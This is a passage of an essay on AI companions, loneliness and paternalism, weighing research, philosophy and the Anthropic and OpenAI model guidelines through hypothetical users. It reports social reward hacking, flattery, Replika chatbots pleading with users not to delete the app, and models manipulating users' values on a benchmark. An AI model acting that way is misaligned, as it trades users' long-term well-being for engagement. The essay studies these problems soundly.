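It is unclear who benefits from chatbots. Researchers at UBC think isolated older people might benefit more than students, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. But loneliness also fell in the trial by Fang and colleagues, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI. Other findings suggest that isolated people do worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. Infobae's *El chatbot que escucha a las 3 de la mañana* (2026) describes a survey of 463 American adults in which people who felt closer to their chatbot were lonelier, unless they also had support from other people. Both findings are correlations, and unhappy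 people may seek more comfort from chatbots. A randomised trial limited to people with almost no human company would be more informative than another survey.

### Socioaffective alignment

Some researchers think developers should treat relationships between people and AI as part of alignment. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, define socioaffective alignment as aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other. Over a long relationship, the AI can change what a person wants and how she judges whether she is getting it.

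Some researchers warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to gain short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, in ways that harm a person's long-term well-being. Examples include flattery and companions that plead with users not to delete the app, as Replika's chatbots have done.

The paper then names three dilemmas and connects each with a basic psychological need.

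| Dilemma | Need | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Present self or future self | Competence | Whether the companion comforts her tonight or encourages her to have a hard conversation |
| Self or system | Autonomy | Whether a new taste is hers if the companion helped to form it |
| AI relationships or human ones | Relatedness | Whether an easy companion leaves her with the patience for Tomas |

The third dilemma is closest to the question of independence. Kirk and colleagues worry that relationships without friction could make people less able to compromise and to accept that others differ from them. They do not say how to weigh the two sides of each dilemma, so the dilemmas are more useful for identifying what to study than for deciding how a companion should behave.

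Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) later tested part of it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, shared feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, and at the other it was cold and formal.

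In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But users of these versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having AI companions in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, an estimated one more person showed this pattern. The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve or harm emotional or social health.

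Developers who choose between models after a single conversation would therefore pick the warmer one and overestimate how much people will like it a month later. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the researchers found that models released in 2025 were already close to that level.

### Far more capable companions

These experiments used models that are now well behind the best available, mostly in short daily conversations. A much better companion could remember years of Ana's life, tell her when she is wrong, ask for her help and encourage her to see her friends. Memory alone may not change much. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people clearly noticed when the AI remembered them, but this had little effect on how attached they became. But four weeks is a poor guide to the effect of ten years of shared memories, and people might never tire of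 a companion that kept changing with them.

The evidence on lost time is easier to extend to better companions because it doesn't depend on the companions being bad company. An hour Ana spends with a companion is usually an hour she doesn't spend with someone else, and a more enjoyable companion would probably take more of her hours. Zhang and colleagues point out that her friends and family then lose company too. Nearly all of these studies measure only the user, so they would miss the effect on Tomas. Researchers could randomly assign AI companions to some members of existing friend groups, then ask the other members whether they had become lonelier.

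Better trials could not settle whether a companion needs a mind or the freedom to refuse. Suppose a future AI companion completely cured Ana's loneliness, and Tomas was equally happy with his. A hedonist would see no problem. A preferentist would ask whether Ana and Tomas, knowing what their companions were, still wanted each other. Someone who agrees with Murdoch would think they had both lost something, and we could not find out whether that is true by measuring their loneliness.

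## Who may decide that a person needs more than they ask for

Whatever Ana and Tomas may have lost, the people who design their AI still have to decide how it should treat them. The decision is hardest when someone knowingly asks for a life that others consider impoverished.

Ruth, a hypothetical 52-year-old, has run a restaurant, gone through a divorce and spent years with friends who argued with her, so she knows what a demanding life is like. She reads about the effects of depending on AI, thinks it over for several months, and then asks an AI to choose her work, home, holidays and company, and to keep challenges, surprises and difficult people away from her. Five years later she is still content. Unlike Ana, who drifted into a similar life, Ruth chose hers before any assistant had influenced her.

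Griffin or Finnis would probably think Ruth is missing something important, but an AI that acted on this view against her wishes would be paternalistic. Paternalism means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress is being paternalistic, even if the patient is happier not knowing.

### The case against interfering

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. He thought people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, so outsiders who interfere tend to get it wrong. This argument is weaker against an AI that has known someone for years and predicts her well. But Mill also thought that a person's way of arranging her life is best partly because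 it is her own, and that still holds if the AI knows better.

Mill would not have admired Ruth's choice. He wrote that someone who lets the world choose their plan of life needs no ability except an ape's ability to imitate. He would have let her friends argue with her, plead with her and even avoid her, but not compel her. An AI could argue with her too, but if it were far more persuasive than any friend, it might change her mind whether or not it was right. Letting it argue with her would then give it more power over her than Mill had in mind.

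Later philosophers added that paternalism is insulting. According to Seana Shiffrin (2000), a paternalist substitutes her own judgment for another person's on a matter that is properly that person's to decide. If Ruth's AI secretly added a surprise to her week, it would wrong her in this way even if she enjoyed the surprise.

Mill made exceptions, such as allowing a bystander to pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because he wants to cross the river and not to fall into it. Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism prevents choices that aren't really voluntary, for example because the person is misinformed or under pressure. Hard paternalism overrides informed, voluntary choices, and Feinberg rejected it. A soft paternalist may check that Ruth understands what she is asking for, but must leave her alone if she does.

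Mill also opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, because freedom cannot justify being "free not to be free". Ruth has kept the right to change her mind, but that right would be worth little if ten years of help left her unable to use it. So even someone who rejects hard paternalism has a reason to care whether Ruth can undo her decision.

### A good that somebody withholds

Alicorn (2012) makes a related objection to Yudkowsky's laws of fun in *Local Ordinances of Fun*. When people in a utopia run by AI can't have something they want, they will know that this is "somebody's fault", because someone believed in a law of fun and built an AI to enforce it. Alicorn expects to resent this the way she resented busywork at school. She plans to try making her own butter one day, but she is glad she doesn't have to make it whenever she wants scrambled eggs.

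Alicorn is also a real example of someone who doesn't want surprises. Her entire comment on the law about leaving people pleasant surprises is a long scream. When a story becomes too suspenseful, she looks up the plot on Wikipedia, and she once walked out partway through a television show to do so. One reader suggested a very mild surprise, in which something she had planned turned out better than expected. She replied that this wouldn't bother her, but that it was no better than knowing in advance. Another reader thought that an AI arranging nice surprises for people would be treating them like pet cats.

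The reader Vladimir Nesov answered that Yudkowsky never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce. Nesov said they teach people to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and that designers should give an AI a way to work out the rules instead of a list of them. This is a fair defence of Yudkowsky, but the objection still applies, because if the AI works out that Ruth should plan her own holidays and refuses to help, she can still blame the people who built it.

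A reader called Bugmaster proposed that people should be able to limit their own abilities temporarily, but that a utopia should never impose limits on them. A climber could switch off her flying device to climb a mountain, knowing she could switch it back on at any moment. The proposal would suit Ruth, who would never switch anything off, but it would suit Yudkowsky less because he thinks an easy way out spoils a challenge.

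Alicorn's objection also applies to help that people get without asking. Suppose an assistant is so helpful that its user stops calling her friends and finds after ten years that she has none left. Its designers would be responsible for making help too easy to get, just as they would be for withholding it.

### Why designers cannot stay neutral

In *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein give the example of a cafeteria manager who has to put the food in some order. Any order will affect what people eat, so the manager can't avoid influencing them. Similarly, an AI has to mention a friend's invitation first or last, and either finish a task or stop and let the user decide.

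Whether people have to opt in or opt out can greatly affect what they choose. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company's pension plan. They found that 49% of employees joined when they had to sign up, compared with 86% when the company enrolled them unless they declined, although everyone had the same options.

This is a good reason to choose defaults carefully for people who have not said what they want, but a weak reason to override Ruth, who has said what she wants. The cafeteria manager has to decide where to put the cake, but can still serve it to a customer who asks for it.

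A stronger reply is that a choice made under an AI's influence may not be the person's own. By the time Ruth is 57, the AI has been choosing her news, work and companions for five years. Her contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement suits her, because she might be just as content if she had only adapted to it. The company that runs the AI may also profit if she keeps using it.

Still, parents, friends and advertisers influence everyone, so a choice can be a person's own even if others influenced it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) that autonomy depends on whether people can reflect critically on their desires and accept or change them. On this view, the AI may tell Ruth truthfully that her old friends were often unkind to her. It must not withhold their apologies, because she would then be reflecting on a false picture of them.

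Ruth's decision at 52 therefore deserves more trust than her approval at 57. Its weakness is that, although she knew what she was giving up, she had never lived the life she was choosing. A few weeks away from the AI, among people it did not select, would give her a better basis for deciding whether to continue.

### Four rules for one request

Designers could give the AI any of four rules for requests like Ruth's.

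| Rule | What the AI does for Ruth | Main cost | Who does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the request | Runs her life as she asked | Mistakes may be hard to undo | People who ask while exhausted or misinformed |
| Protect the goods unless the person opts out | Leaves decisions to her until she tells it to stop | Annoys people who know what they want | People who need the protection and opt out anyway |
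| Keep the option open | Runs her life, but makes sure she could take it back | Effort spent on abilities she may never use | People who never think of using their options |
| Bar influence she would have rejected beforehand | Runs her life, but does not change her in ways she ruled out | Gives her earlier self power over what comes later | People who never considered the change |

Doing what Ruth asks respects her, and it may be the best rule for her. But a man whose wife died last month could send the same message because he can't face another decision, and the AI would treat him the same way. The rule also needs an exception for obligations to others. Mill thought conduct stops being a person's own affair when it violates a definite duty to someone else, so it would matter if Ruth had a teenage son at home.

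Ruth can opt out of protective defaults in about a minute. The defaults might help the widower through his worst months if he leaves them on, but he can opt out as quickly as she can, and he may be more desperate to do so. Making it harder to opt out would protect him better but treat her worse. Designers also have to decide which goods to protect. A default that leaves major decisions to people is easier to defend than one that arranges surprises for them, which some people plainly dislike.

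Keeping the option open protects what Nussbaum calls a capability without requiring anyone to use it (which she calls functioning). The AI may run everything as long as Ruth could take over. For that, it would have to keep records she can understand, leave her money in her own name, make sure she regularly hears from people it did not choose, and stop when she tells it to.

However, some abilities last only if people use them. Nussbaum accepts that governments may sometimes promote a functioning itself when other capabilities depend on it, within limits set by respect for people's choices. The AI could suggest that Ruth run her own life for one weekend a year. If she refuses, it could still teach her to budget again later, but it could not count on restoring a friendship, because a friend she has not called for ten years may no longer want to hear from her. The rule therefore protects skills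 better than relationships.

Before it starts, the AI could ask Ruth which changes in herself she would accept, to rule out influence she would have rejected. She might not mind losing interest in cooking but refuse to grow apart from her sister. The AI could then run nearly everything, since she has agreed to that, but it could not make visits to her sister gradually less convenient until she stopped going.

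Earlier wishes can also bind people too tightly. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He expects to lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document committing him to the gift, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs her to. Years later he begs her to revoke it, and it is hard to say whether she should follow his earlier wishes or his present ones.

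The rule is easier to accept if it restricts only what the AI does. If Ruth quarrels with her sister and wants nothing more to do with her, the AI should not hold Ruth to what she said at 52. But after the AI has run Ruth's life for eight years, it may be impossible to tell whether the quarrel would have happened without it.

The AI could combine these rules by leaving major decisions to people by default, letting Ruth opt out once it has checked that she understands, keeping her decision reversible and avoiding influence she ruled out. If Ruth cares about being able to change her mind, a preferentist can accept all of this except the default for her sake. An objective list theorist may still think her life is worse than it could be, but can accept the arrangement because respecting her choice also matters.

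### Letting people define flourishing for themselves

In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues propose that AI should actively help people flourish and that users should decide what flourishing means. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe most existing work as "negative alignment", which tries to stop AI from causing harm. They consider this necessary but incomplete, as psychology was when it studied mental illness and paid little attention to what makes a life good.

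Laukkonen and colleagues compare an AI's behaviour to movement across a landscape. Safety rules keep it out of the dangerous valleys but leave a large area of behaviour that is merely "not unsafe". Positive alignment would add other valleys that draw it towards behaviour that benefits people. They hope this would also prevent faults such as flattery, which developers now often correct one at a time after the damage is done. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence they cite for it, that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms, concerns people rather than language models.

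Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to support flourishing in a way that is "pluralistic, polycentric, context-sensitive, and user-authored". "Polycentric" means many legitimate bodies would oversee AI, so no single company or government would impose its own idea of a good life. "User-authored" means people and communities would choose the goals. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast "consented guidance", where a person authorises an AI to hold her to her own higher goals, with "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets those goals for her.

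A student who wants to write better could therefore choose an AI that refuses to write her essays. Ruth could choose one that simply follows instructions, which the paper explicitly allows. This answers Alicorn's objection, since people would choose for themselves what the AI withholds.

The proposal is less helpful for people who never choose. The pension study suggests many would keep whatever the developer gave them, so the developer would still decide for them. Laukkonen and colleagues also reject satisfying preferences without considering whether they are appropriate, but if users choose the goals, it is unclear who could call Ruth's inappropriate. People may also ask an AI to help them describe the life they want. If Ruth's AI drafted most of the description and she approved it with a few changes, she would be its author only in a weak sense.

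### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers already have to give their models some answer to this question. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and behaviour the company wants from Claude. Joe Carlsmith, who defended Jim's right to his trashy television, wrote significant parts of it. OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of the new version's five underlying values.

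Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to respect people's choices. Anthropic wants Claude to accept a user's right to make decisions about her own life. If she plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is hers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI takes supporting agency to mean strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to compare job offers. The model may assume from earlier conversations that she values predictable hours, but it should tell her it is assuming this so that she can correct it.

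Anthropic gives more detailed guidance on dependence. It considers reliance acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support. Anthropic also thinks people can depend on AI for information as they depend on a good doctor, provided their trust responds to how reliable the AI is. OpenAI's October revision added defaults on supporting human agency. A year earlier, the company had added a section on respecting users' ties to the wider world, which warned against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

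Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude can draw on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery and encouraging isolation as harmful, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty, real connection and support for growth as signs of care. This is close to an objective list of goods, although Anthropic bases it on common human experience rather than a theory of well-being. Newsroom America describes OpenAI's value of care as attending to people's circumstances, following relevant norms and doing reliable work. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets that the company removed passages telling the model to love humanity and be curious.

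Neither company wants its models to hold people's attention for its own sake. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because they benefit from the company, not because they feel compelled. In an explanation of the Model Spec published before the October revision, OpenAI said it intended to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Ruth spends most of her day with her AI. Whether this meets either standard depends on whether the time is good for her, which people disagree about.

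Anthropic and OpenAI differ most clearly on what a model should do with its prediction of what someone would want on reflection. Anthropic asks Claude to use such predictions when it judges whether reliance is healthy. OpenAI is more wary. The new Model Spec, as quoted by thezvi, allows a model to point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but the model must not treat its guess about her eventual decision as one she has already made. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism.

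Both would probably treat Ruth similarly. She has already reflected for months, so Claude has good reason to think she endorses the arrangement, and OpenAI's model would mention anything she had overlooked and then go ahead. They might treat the widower differently. Claude has more room to avoid encouraging a dependence it expects him to regret, while OpenAI's model should help him think and then accept what he decides. Claude will have been paternalistic if it has misjudged him, but he may lose a great deal if OpenAI's model accepts a decision he makes in despair.

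Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its answer works more like a policy than a single choice. Suppose 900 of them are like Ruth and 100 are exhausted and will regret handing over their lives. Claude could ask everyone to wait a week and confirm. If waiting does each person 1 point of harm, the total is 1,000 points. If 40 of the exhausted people change their minds and each avoids 50 points of harm, the delay prevents 2,000 points and is worthwhile. If only 20 people were exhausted and eight changed their minds, it would prevent just 400, less than the harm from waiting. The numbers are invented, but an AI could reasonably make Ruth wait for this kind of reason without thinking that anything was wrong with her judgment. Asking whether anything has happened to her recently might distinguish her from the widower with less harm.

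OpenAI also deals with a small version of the Russian nobleman's problem. A user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask whether she wants to make an exception, and if she does, it should order the cake. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should not ask.

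Under OpenAI's rule, a later instruction overrides an earlier one because it comes from the same person with the same authority. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. OpenAI's rule would always let Ruth take back her decisions, even if she had once told the AI never to return them. It is less help to someone who fears becoming like Ruth, because she could tell the AI to make her keep deciding things for herself and then cancel that instruction whenever she is tired.

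App makers also affect how these models behave. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it a relationship persona, for example in a companion app, as long as Claude stays honest. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit that constitution. A person's protection can therefore depend on which product she uses.

### Whether the models comply

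Publishing rules does not ensure that a model follows them. When Anthropic announced the constitution in January 2026, it warned that Claude's answers might not always conform to it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI similarly acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec.

The most relevant test is *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson, Jacob Haimes and Jacy Reese Anthis. It measures whether language models ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating users' values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to users, encourage learning, and maintain social boundaries. Language models also wrote the simulated users' messages and graded the answers. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and differed greatly between developers. More capable models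 were not consistently better.

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values. This matters for Ruth, because an AI that is good at encouraging people to learn and decide for themselves might also try to talk her out of wanting an easy life. An average score would hide this conflict. The researchers chose their own standards, so a low score does not show that a model broke its developer's rules.

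*SpecEval* comes closer to testing compliance, because it compares models with their own developers' written rules. It covered 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Flaws in the rules may cause some of these failures. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models requests that forced them to choose between two legitimate values. The models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the rules were contradictory or unclear. Ruth's request also forces such a choice, between respect for her decision and concern for her long-term flourishing.

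These tests all date from 2025, so they cannot show whether newer models follow the current documents. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied also took place before Anthropic published the constitution. Researchers could now send current models the same request from simulated users with different backgrounds, and check whether the models treat a calm adult differently from someone newly bereaved. But this would test only the first answer, and an AI that responded perfectly to Ruth's original request could still stop mentioning her sister's invitations three years later. To test the rules on dependence, researchers would also have to follow the same users for years.
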